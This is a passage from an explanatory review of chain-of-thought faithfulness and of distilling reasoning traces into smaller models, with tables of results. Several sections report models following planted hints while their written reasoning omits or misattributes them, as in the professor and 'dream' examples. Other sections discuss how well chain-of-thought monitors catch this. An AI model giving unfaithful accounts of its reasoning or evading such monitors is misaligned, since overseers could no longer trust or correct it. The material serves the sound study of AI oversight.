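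- **Adding a mistake.** They replaced one sentence with a faulty version and let the model continue from there.
- **Paraphrasing.** Another model, which could not see the question, reworded the first part of the text.
- **Filler.** They replaced the whole text with rows of dots.

In one question, 30 percent of a population own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2 percent of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24 percent to 20 percent in the written steps but not in the question, the model followed the altered steps and arrived at 6 percent. This was not among the options, so it chose 4.67 percent.

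To summarise the effect of cutting, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the text it saw, and measured the area over the curve (AOC):

AOC = Σₙ wₙ ∫₀¹ (1 − mₙ(f)) df

Here mₙ(f) is the share of answers that stay the same when the model sees a fraction f of an n-sentence chain, and wₙ is the share of chains with n sentences. An AOC of 0 means that the answer never changes, however early the chain stops. The same calculation works when mistakes are added to the chain.

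| Task | AOC, text cut | AOC, mistake added | Accuracy without steps (%) | Accuracy with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
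| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Removing the text altogether changed more than 60 percent of answers on AQuA, the algebra questions that Ling and colleagues collected, but fewer than 10 percent on the three science sets. On LogiQA, the written steps often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so they must have made correct answers wrong nearly as often as they corrected wrong ones.

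Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly all tasks, which makes it unlikely that the model was hiding useful information in its choice of words. Filler did not raise accuracy either, in line with Wei and colleagues' earlier test with dots. (Training can teach a model to use filler.)

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often writing out steps changed the answer in models of different sizes. A model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one on seven of the eight tasks, and on six of them more often than any smaller model. The smallest models gained little from writing steps, while the largest could often answer without them. Addition problems showed the same pattern, with the answer depending less on the written steps as models grew larger or the sums became easier.

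This does not mean that larger models write less honest explanations, because a model that gets a question right both with and without its steps will give the same answer whether or not the steps describe how it reasons. A changed answer does not establish full faithfulness either. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that such tests cannot prove that the model relies only on its written steps, or that those steps contain all the relevant computation.

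### Hints that work through the steps

The two kinds of test can disagree about the same chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a mention test does not distinguish an unfaithful text from an incomplete one. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network, and a hint may change the steps without being mentioned in them.

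One of their examples asks whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model wrote that mercury's high viscosity would hold the coin back, and answered no. When told that a professor favoured yes, it wrote that mercury has a very low viscosity and would carry the coin along, and answered yes. It did not mention the professor, so it failed the mention test, but the hint had evidently changed its reasoning.

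To measure how much of a hint's influence passes through the text, Zaman and Srivastava swapped texts between the two versions of a question. Let x be the original question and x_h the one with the hint, and let c and c_h be the chains of thought the model wrote for them. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)]

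The direct effect is the change in the answer from adding the hint but keeping the original text. The indirect effect is the change from using the text produced with the hint but leaving the hint itself out. Suppose the probability of "yes" in the mercury example is 5 percent with neither the hint nor the new text, 25 percent with only the hint, and 65 percent with only the new text. The direct effect is then 20 points and the indirect effect 60, so the written argument has more influence than the professor's opinion.

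Zaman and Srivastava found that, with the professor hint, the indirect effect averaged over many questions was above zero for all three small models on all three tasks, even though these chains of thought did not mention the hint. This challenges the reading of Turpin's results in *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, which describes Turpin's method as roughly holding the chain of thought constant while the bias varies. In the mercury example, the chain of thought changes along with the answer.

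However, the indirect effect may overstate how much the reasoning steps matter. The chains of thought that Zaman and Srivastava print end by stating an answer. If they left that sentence in the text they swapped, the model could have copied the answer without using the steps before it.

They also replaced reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint with three dots. On OpenBookQA, Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, switched to the professor's answer on 84 questions and did not acknowledge the hint in 55 of them. In 31 of those 55 cases, its answer changed when dots replaced its reasoning, so the hint alone had not been enough to produce the professor's answer. The reasoning mattered much less when a metadata tag stated the answer outright. For Llama-3.3-70B, removing the reasoning then changed only 1 of 471 answers, which suggests that the model was copying the tag and writing a justification for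 it.

(The judge that looked for acknowledgements was unreliable and found only 31 percent of those that people identified. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests on small and large models using only texts with no hint words at all, the overall pattern was the same.)

Their remaining argument is weaker. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that adopted the hinted answer would acknowledge the hint:

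faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that adopted the hinted answer, c is the number of those that acknowledged the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, one small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored nearly 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that much apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness.

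But if 128 responses adopted the answer and only 16 acknowledged the hint, faithful@16 would already be about 0.9. The measure rises with k whenever some responses acknowledge the hint and others do not. A user normally sees one response, and in this example seven out of eight responses would not acknowledge the hint.

Part of the dispute is about what an explanation should do. Barez and colleagues say that a faithful chain of thought must disclose all the relevant causes of a conclusion, though it need not match the computation one to one. The mercury solution fails that standard even if the model relied on every word of it, because it doesn't mention the professor.

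### Rationalising and computing

Emmons and colleagues interpret these results differently in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish a chain of thought that rationalises an answer from one that computes it. A model can repeat a professor's answer without written reasoning, so whatever it writes may be a justification added afterwards. If it cannot work out what a hint means in a single run, some of that work must appear in the text. For this reason, they restrict their measurements to difficult tasks in a later paper.

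*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested Gemini models with simple hints and with complex hints that required calculation. It found that the models often followed simple hints without saying so. With complex hints, they chose the hinted answer little more often than with no hint, and when they did follow a hint, they worked through it openly.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how much the judgement of whether a model's reasoning is faithful depends on the definition of faithfulness. In one example, the model is given a clue reading "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It fails to solve the original problem, then writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, which is 16. It later adds 7 and answers 23.

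A mention test counts this as unfaithful, because the model attributes the numbers to a dream and never acknowledges the clue. METR's relaxed definition counts it as faithful, because the text contains every major step from the clue to the answer:

8 × 2 = 16, 16 + 7 = 23

If the model had written only that the answer, 23, came from divine inspiration, it would have failed both tests. The dream is a false account of where the numbers came from, but a reader can still see the calculation and notice that it is unrelated to the original problem.

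METR tested two Claude models and a Qwen model with 131 clues of varying difficulty, using mathematics problems the models could not solve without the clues. It classed a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model, when it had to answer immediately, gave the correct interpretation a probability of at most 1 percent. Among 21,272 traces with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Under a stricter test that required the model to mention the clue, models were still not reliably faithful, even on complex clues.

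METR also gave another model, o3, the problem and the trace but not the clue. From these, o3 correctly identified 99.3 percent of the cases in which a model had used a clue and 96.2 percent of those in which it had not. The cases without clue use came from problems the models could sometimes solve, so differences between the problems may have made detection easier. METR had also used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably. Later test suites examine monitorability across many more kinds of behaviour.

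Dhoot repeated Emmons and colleagues' experiment on 11 models. One complex hint gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hint points to C. With simple hints, the rate at which models followed the hint without acknowledging it rose by 3 to 38 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. With complex hints, the rate rose by at most 5 points.

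Whether a hint is simple or complex depends on the model. Dhoot found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could decode hints based on multiplying large numbers without a chain of thought, which most of the other models needed. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models rely less on their written reasoning. A task that today's models can solve only by writing out their steps may therefore not require later models to do so.

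Models also often write out reasoning they could do silently. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. In Dhoot's tests, models failed to mention less than 30 percent of the hints they followed, even when they could decode them without writing. This habit is useful to an overseer, but further training could remove it.

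A model that has to write out part of its reasoning to reach an answer can still omit the rest. It must work through a coded clue before using it, but a fact such as the patient's sex in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment needs no decoding and can influence the answer without being mentioned.

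## 2025 to 2026: long reasoning traces are distilled into smaller models

Together with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on R1's output. They were open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, trained on the same 804,745 examples as R1 in its third stage of training. These included about 395,000 examples in mathematics, 211,000 in programming and 178,000 general requests. The average example had about 5,400 tokens, far longer than the few sentences that student models learned from in 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek made two or three passes through the data with the ordinary fine-tuning loss and used no reinforcement learning.

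For comparison, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, as it had trained R1-Zero. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives these scores, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without long reasoning | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
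| Qwen 1.5 billion, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32 billion, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The two larger Qwen models started from the same base. One was trained with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, over five million attempts in total, but still scored 26 points lower on AIME than the distilled model. The gap was still 23 points with majority voting over 64 attempts, so lower consistency doesn't fully explain it.

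Distillation probably worked better than reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that a model already finds, and a 32-billion-parameter base model seldom solves the hardest problems. R1 is about 20 times as large and had already found solutions that the smaller model could learn from. Fine-tuning also provides a target for every token, whereas an outcome reward provides one number for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long.

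Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, also found that distillation outperformed reinforcement learning, using only 920 examples. Their distilled model used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions much more often than the one trained by reinforcement learning. They interpret this as more flexible reasoning, but word counts alone are not enough to tell whether the model learned a better method or just copied its teacher's style.

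DeepSeek's comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which was about 147,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero and R1 on top of pretraining. The comparison also does not show that reinforcement learning is useless for small models, because DeepSeek trained its released distilled models without it and expected that adding it could improve them substantially.

### A thousand examples

Within weeks of R1's release, two groups got strong results from about 1,000 examples. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini reasoning model write a trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could answer. They then drew 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this selection took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

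In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) reduced tens of millions of mathematics problems to 817. They dropped problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve in a few attempts, then those that stronger reasoning models solved too often. People and several models supplied solutions, and the team kept the ones that spelled out the crucial steps and included frequent checks of their results.

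The table compares Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters after training on different sets of traces.

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| s1, random choice from the pool | 1,000 | 36.7 |
| s1, chosen only for variety | 1,000 | 26.7 |
| s1, final selection | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| s1, whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 |
| Bespoke Labs, traces from R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 |
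| DeepSeek, traces from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 |

Careful selection clearly helped. It is less clear whether the other 58,000 examples in the s1 pool added anything, since AIME has only 30 problems and Muennighoff and colleagues estimated the true difference in score at between −13 and +20 points. Training on the whole pool took 394 GPU hours, compared with 7 for the selected examples.

An automatic grader marked only 53.6 percent of the solutions in the 1,000 traces as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they cared more about capturing the reasoning process than about correct results.

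They also found a simple way to make the trained model reason for longer, called budget forcing. When the model was about to end its trace, the decoding program blocked the end marker and inserted the word "Wait". In one case the model had counted two r's in "raspberry"; after the inserted word it counted again and found three. Budget forcing raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, which is two more problems solved. The gain then levelled off, and blocking the marker too often made the model repeat itself in loops.

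### Why so few can be enough

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and size as Qwen2.5-32B, but its pretraining data were poorer, particularly in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0 percent on AIME, against 57.1 percent for the newer model. A few hundred traces can get a model that already knows the mathematics to work at length and check itself, but they evidently cannot supply mathematics missing from pretraining. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning could raise a Qwen model's GSM8K score by adjusting 13 parameters.

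A student's size matters too. After training on the 17,000 traces from Bespoke Labs, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.3 percent on AIME 2024, but a 7-billion-parameter model scored only 14.3 percent. Small students needed far more data. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models that scored 29.3 percent with 114,000 examples, 60.7 percent with a million and 69.0 percent with 1.2 million, although they also improved their choice of data along the way.

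The small datasets also took more computation to build than their size suggests. Muennighoff and colleagues generated 59,000 traces and kept 1,000, and Ye and colleagues ran strong reasoning models over a large pool of problems to select their 817. Even at 32 billion parameters, the best result in the table came from the largest dataset.

### What a million examples should contain

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices matter when building such a dataset. They typically generated 31,600 examples in one domain, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

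The choice of questions had the largest effect. The average ranged from 21.6 to 38.8 percent depending on where the programming questions came from. Mixing in more sources did not help, as the two best together gave 41.3 percent and a mixture of 16 gave 36.4 percent. Keeping questions that a language model rated as hard, or answered at great length, worked better than choosing at random. Collecting 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions.

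Filtering the answers brought no clear benefit. For mathematics, removing solutions that a GPT model judged wrong gave an average score of 40.0 percent, while removing the same number at random gave 41.6 percent. This agrees with the s1 result, and with Ho and colleagues' earlier finding that discarding faulty solutions lowered a student model's score.

Models trained on reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, did better than those trained on traces from R1, a stronger model. Their average scores were 1.9 points higher with programming data and 2.6 points higher with mathematics data, even though R1 itself beats QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on another science test.

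Guha and colleagues therefore used QwQ to write the final 1.2 million examples and did not filter its answers. Their 7-billion-parameter student scored 53.3 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0 percent for DeepSeek's student of the same size. They report a larger lead on GPQA Diamond, 53.7 percent to 33.2 percent. But DeepSeek measured 49.1 percent for its own student, so most of that lead may come from how Guha and colleagues ran the test.

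### Training on the student's own mistakes

The drawback of training on a teacher's text is that the student learns in the teacher's contexts instead of its own, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* pointed out in 2025. Long traces make this worse. If each token a student writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one its teacher would never write, the student's chance of completing a 5,000-token trace without such a token is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, less than 1 percent.

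On-policy distillation removes the mismatch, because the student writes the text. Let π_θ be the student and π_T the teacher. Training minimises

L(θ) = E[ Σₜ D_KL( π_θ(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_T(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ]

where the student writes the text y in response to question x, and

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

This is the reverse KL divergence. It weights each possible token a by the student's probability, so it is large when the student often generates tokens that have low probability under the teacher. Ordinary distillation minimises the forward KL divergence, which weights tokens by the teacher's probability and is large when the student gives low probability to tokens the teacher often generates.

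Suppose the student continues "2 cans of 3 balls make" with two tokens, each chosen from only two options. It mistakenly writes "5" and then "wait".

| Position | Possible token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| First | 5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Second, after "5" | balls | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second, after "5" | wait | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The divergences at the two positions are

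first: 0.6 log(0.6/0.98) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.02) ≈ 0.90

second: 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

A cheaper method, introduced earlier, scores only the tokens that the student actually wrote:

"5": log(0.02/0.4) ≈ −3.00

"wait": log(0.4/0.1) ≈ +1.39

The mistake becomes less likely and the attempt to correct it more likely. GRPO would give both tokens the same credit.

The token-level scores, which take less compute, are noisy. In this example they add up to a loss of 1.61, while the full divergences add up to 1.13. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about research on the method's failures, reports that token-level estimates are brittle on long tasks. The scores also measure only what the teacher would have written at each point, not whether the student uses the words it writes to reach its answer.

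### Results and costs

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), by Agarwal and colleagues, tested the idea before reasoning models existed. In one experiment, the teacher, a small T5 model fine-tuned on GSM8K, solved 20.5 percent of the test problems. The student, the same model without this fine-tuning, solved 14.4 percent. After distillation, the student outperformed its teacher, and it did best when trained on its own text.

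The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) directly compares distillation with reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen team first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on text from teacher models, then continued training it in two ways. The table shows accuracy in percent, with pass@64 in brackets.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' text only | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | not given |
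| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computation. The Qwen team also notes that only distillation raised pass@64, which would mean it extended the range of problems the student could solve. This matches Yue and colleagues' finding, but each increase is one extra problem out of 30, so it is weak evidence on its own.

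Thinking Machines Lab reported savings of 50 to 100 times over reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) traces savings of this size to the student needing 7 to 10 times fewer updates, with the rest coming from shorter texts and smaller batches. It attributes the efficiency to the extra information gained by scoring every token. Maginative's article *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* presents 1,800 and 17,920 GPU hours as Thinking Machines' own result, but those figures come from the Qwen experiment. None of these savings account for the compute used to train the teacher.

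On-policy distillation does not work with every teacher, even when the teacher scores higher than the student on benchmarks. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions: the student and teacher must have compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher must be able to do something that the student has not already met in training. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tries to push students past their teachers by exaggerating the differences between the teacher and a reference model, such as a version of the teacher from before its reinforcement learning.

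### How open-weight developers combine the methods

Developers of open-weight models now often combine fine-tuning on a teacher's text, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that also process images. The smaller models are trained with the Qwen3 recipe. They first learn basic reasoning from teachers' responses, then write their own responses while training brings their token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The report describes reinforcement learning as a separate stage, on tasks that a program can check. For questions with images, the team had an early version of its largest model try each question 16 times and discarded any that it never answered correctly.

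*Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) used this two-phase recipe to train a 4-billion-parameter student. The student first trained on 20,000 solutions from a 30-billion-parameter teacher, with a mixture of the forward KL divergence and the ordinary loss. It then made four attempts at each of 50,000 other questions, with the reverse KL divergence as its loss.

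Distillation can also merge specialist models. A developer can use reinforcement learning to train separate models for mathematics, programming and other domains, then use each as a teacher for a single student. The company VESSL AI argues that the alternatives have worse side effects, because training on all domains at once makes them interfere with one another, and training on them in sequence makes the model forget earlier ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a model report cited in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), describes training that combines reinforcement learning in successive domains with on-policy distillation across several of them.

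### Traces in the student's own manner

The need for compatible patterns of thinking may explain why Guha and colleagues found QwQ to be a better teacher than R1, since QwQ and their student both belong to the Qwen family. Wang (2026) tested a related idea in *TraceForge* by keeping a teacher's answers and rewriting the reasoning in the student's style.

The data were 5,000 examples of programming work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, including its reasoning and answers. Wang trained a Qwen model to take a conversation and its answer and write the trace that a Qwen model might have produced. Wang also trained a second model to distinguish these traces from real ones, then trained the two against each other for five rounds. The student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, was trained on Fable 5's answers with either the original or the rewritten traces.

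Rewriting raised the student's scores on two programming tests, from 64.6 to 68.3 percent on HumanEval+ and from 52.4 to 59.5 percent on MBPP+. Scores on three general tests, which the student answered without reasoning, hardly changed. Wang trained each student only once, and the training was unstable. With the original traces, the HumanEval+ score dropped from 61.6 to 33.5 percent partway through training and then recovered, so the final difference of 3.7 points, or six problems, could easily be chance. The MBPP+ evidence is stronger because the student trained on rewritten traces led at every checkpoint.

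A familiar reasoning style was not enough. The student scored only 47.0 and 24.6 percent when it trained on reasoning and answers from Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in its own family. This comparison changed the answers as well as the traces, so the traces alone may not explain the low scores. Wang also saw this student fall into repetitive loops, and suspects that this can happen when the teacher was itself trained by distillation.

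The rewritten traces cannot be a record of how Fable 5 worked, because the model that wrote them started from the finished answer, as STaR did when it used hints. Yet the student performed at least as well when trained on them as when trained on the originals. Shen and colleagues also found that students trained on reconstructed traces matched or outperformed those trained on the teachers' original traces across several benchmarks.

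### Answering from unfinished reasoning

A model can also be its own teacher. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, trained models to cope when a user or a cost limit cuts their reasoning short. A frozen copy of the model writes a full trace r and an answer y to question x. The copy in training sees only the first part of the trace, r̄, cut at a random point, and learns to give the same answer by minimising

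L = D_KL( p_teacher(y | x, r) ‖ p_student(y | x, r̄) )

The loss covers only the answer tokens. In the tennis-ball problem, the teacher might receive the whole solution and the student only "2 cans of 3 balls", but the student would still be trained to give "11" about the same probability as the teacher does.

The table shows Qwen3-4B's percent accuracy before and after this training. The researchers trained a separate model for each dataset. Dolci Math is the harder of the two datasets.

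| Reasoning tokens allowed | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | Dolci Math, before | Dolci Math, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.3 | 63.5 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| 512 | 83.2 | 92.1 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 2,048 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 17.2 | 19.9 |
| 8,192 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 34.2 | 24.2 |

Accuracy rose greatly on easy problems with a low token limit, but fell by 10 points on hard problems with a high one. Some of the benefit carried over to other tests. Training on GSM8K questions raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.4 to 58.8 percent with a limit of 512 tokens, but lowered it from 91.4 to 86.2 percent with a limit of 8,192.

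The trained models also wrote shorter traces when nothing cut them off, even though the loss contains no term for length. This training encourages a model to settle on its answer before it finishes writing its reasoning. The model should therefore keep its original answer more often when Lanham and colleagues' test cuts its reasoning short, which would be a sign that the later steps matter less to the answer.

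### Inherited length and uneven transfer

Silvestri and Cetin warn that distillation can lead students to reproduce their teachers' long, unnecessary reasoning. Developers often select for length as well. Muennighoff and colleagues favoured long traces as a sign of difficulty, and the solutions that Ye and colleagues rated most highly produced students that wrote longer responses. But longer reasoning is not always better. When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled repeatedly until every response fell below a length limit, lower limits gave higher accuracy. They suggest that a model tends to write short traces when it is on the right track from the start, while long traces often contain mistakes and backtracking.

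Distillation can pass on shorter reasoning in the same way. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), about a program for training language models, describes a Qwen3.5 model that learned to reason more briefly from a teacher through on-policy distillation. The model kept its accuracy, and the training used no reward for solving the tasks.

Training a student on traces from one domain does not always help it in another. In Guha and colleagues' tests, the student initially averaged about 46 percent in mathematics, 29 percent in science and 17 percent in programming. Training on QwQ's mathematics traces raised mathematics to 71.6 percent and science to 53.2 percent but lowered programming to 10.9 percent. Training on programming traces raised all three scores, to 58.7 percent in mathematics, 44.6 percent in science and 29.5 percent in programming.

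Results conflict for the 114,000 examples that Guha and colleagues released earlier. When Ye and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on them, its AIME score tripled, but its score fell from 48.0 to 42.9 percent on GPQA and from 56.7 to 39.0 percent on a Chinese test of elementary mathematics. Their own 817 examples raised these two scores to 66.7 and 76.2 percent, although they contained no Chinese and no science questions. But Guha and colleagues found that the same 114,000 examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model's GPQA score from 24.6 to 44.1 percent, so the losses may depend on the student model or on how the researchers ran the tests.

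## 2025 to 2026: what a student model learns from a trace

In several studies, removing faulty solutions from the training data helped student models little or not at all, and in one, training on rewritten traces worked about as well as training on the originals. A student model can evidently learn without an accurate record of its teacher's reasoning. To find out which features of a trace matter, researchers have damaged traces in controlled ways before training on them.

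### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces from an early version of QwQ, all with correct answers. They then repeated the training with altered data. To change the content, they used traces with wrong answers, replaced digits at random, or removed sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but". To change the structure, they had another model divide each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems. In these structural tests, they left the worked solution after the trace intact.

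| Training data | Average score on four mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| No sentences with words such as "wait" | 63.0 |
| 50 percent of digits random | 64.2 |
| 70 percent of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps from other problems | 44.5 |

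One test has only 30 problems and another has 40, so differences of two or three points on them mean little. The damage from structural changes is much larger. The student trained on shuffled steps began over 92 percent of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The student trained on steps from other problems sometimes wrote a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

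Li and colleagues conclude that structure is critical and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The second claim is too strong, since the model's performance collapsed when all the digits were random. The fine-tuning loss may explain why the collapse came so late. With 70 percent of digits replaced at random, the original digit still appears 37 percent of the time (30 percent untouched and 7 percent by chance), while each of the nine wrong digits appears only 7 percent of the time. A student that minimises the loss will still give the right digit the highest probability. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the data contain no arithmetic to learn. Structure also depends partly on meaning, because the order of steps matters only if later steps build on earlier ones.

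*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that, on small tasks such as multiplication, removing everything except numbers and symbols from the chain of thought had little effect on accuracy, though the intermediate results had to be kept. The paper concludes that the text mainly stores these results.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Natural-language reasoning is hard to check line by line. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore used a task with exact rules, which is to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Their traces record a run of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and always takes the square n with the lowest value of

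f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) estimates the number still to go, by adding the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. Each line of the trace adds a square to the list or closes one, and gives its coordinates and both costs. A program can replay the trace and reject it at the first illegal operation.

The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model's training data contained only mazes and correct paths. The data for other models also included either the A* trace for each maze or a "swapped" trace from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding correct paths. The table shows results on new mazes of the type used in training. Trace validity is the percentage of correct paths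 that came with a valid trace.

| Mazes | Training text | Correct paths (%) | Trace validity (%) | Correct paths after GRPO (%) | Trace validity after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Paths only | 10.0 | – | – | – |
| Without loops | Correct traces | 79.9 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 98.2 |
| Without loops | Swapped traces | 83.3 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Random walls | Correct traces | 56.2 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 43.4 |
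| Random walls | Swapped traces | 89.1 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |

Irrelevant traces worked at least as well as correct ones and far better than none. Reinforcement learning did not make them relevant. In the mazes with random walls, it also made the model trained on correct traces more accurate but its traces less valid. An outcome reward can therefore weaken a connection that fine-tuning had established.

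Valmeekam and colleagues also report a pronounced lack of correlation between correct paths and valid traces. Their figures do not support this for the model trained on correct traces of mazes without loops. Across all five types of maze in their tests, they imply that roughly 95 percent of its correct paths came with a valid trace, compared with about 3 percent of its wrong paths at most. (Part of this association is built in, because the checker also rejects a trace if the model's path does not follow from it.)

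It is unclear why irrelevant traces help. They may work as filler tokens do, or teach the model how squares on the grid connect. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that intermediate tokens can act as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, even if people can't interpret them. Consistency seems to matter too. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when they swapped some of the traces and recovered as the swapped share approached 100%.

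Trace length was also not a reliable sign of how hard a maze was. On familiar mazes, the rank correlation between trace length and the number of operations A* needed was 0.98. On mazes with random walls, which the model had not trained on, it was 0.02.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar test with pretrained models and questions about short texts. One question is where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also at Haigazian University. According to the text, he was at the university from 1965 to 1966 and at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace gives the question type ("during") and the fact about the museum. An incorrect trace gives another type and an irrelevant job, but the training example still ends with the correct answer, the museum.

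The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each kind of training and how often the student's own trace cited the right fact. CoTemp has questions about overlapping events, MARCO has real search queries, and bAbI has simple reasoning puzzles.

| Student and test | Answers: no traces | Answers: correct traces | Answers: incorrect traces | Right fact: correct traces | Right fact: incorrect traces |
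|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 79.0 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 40.6 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 24.7 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 75.5 |

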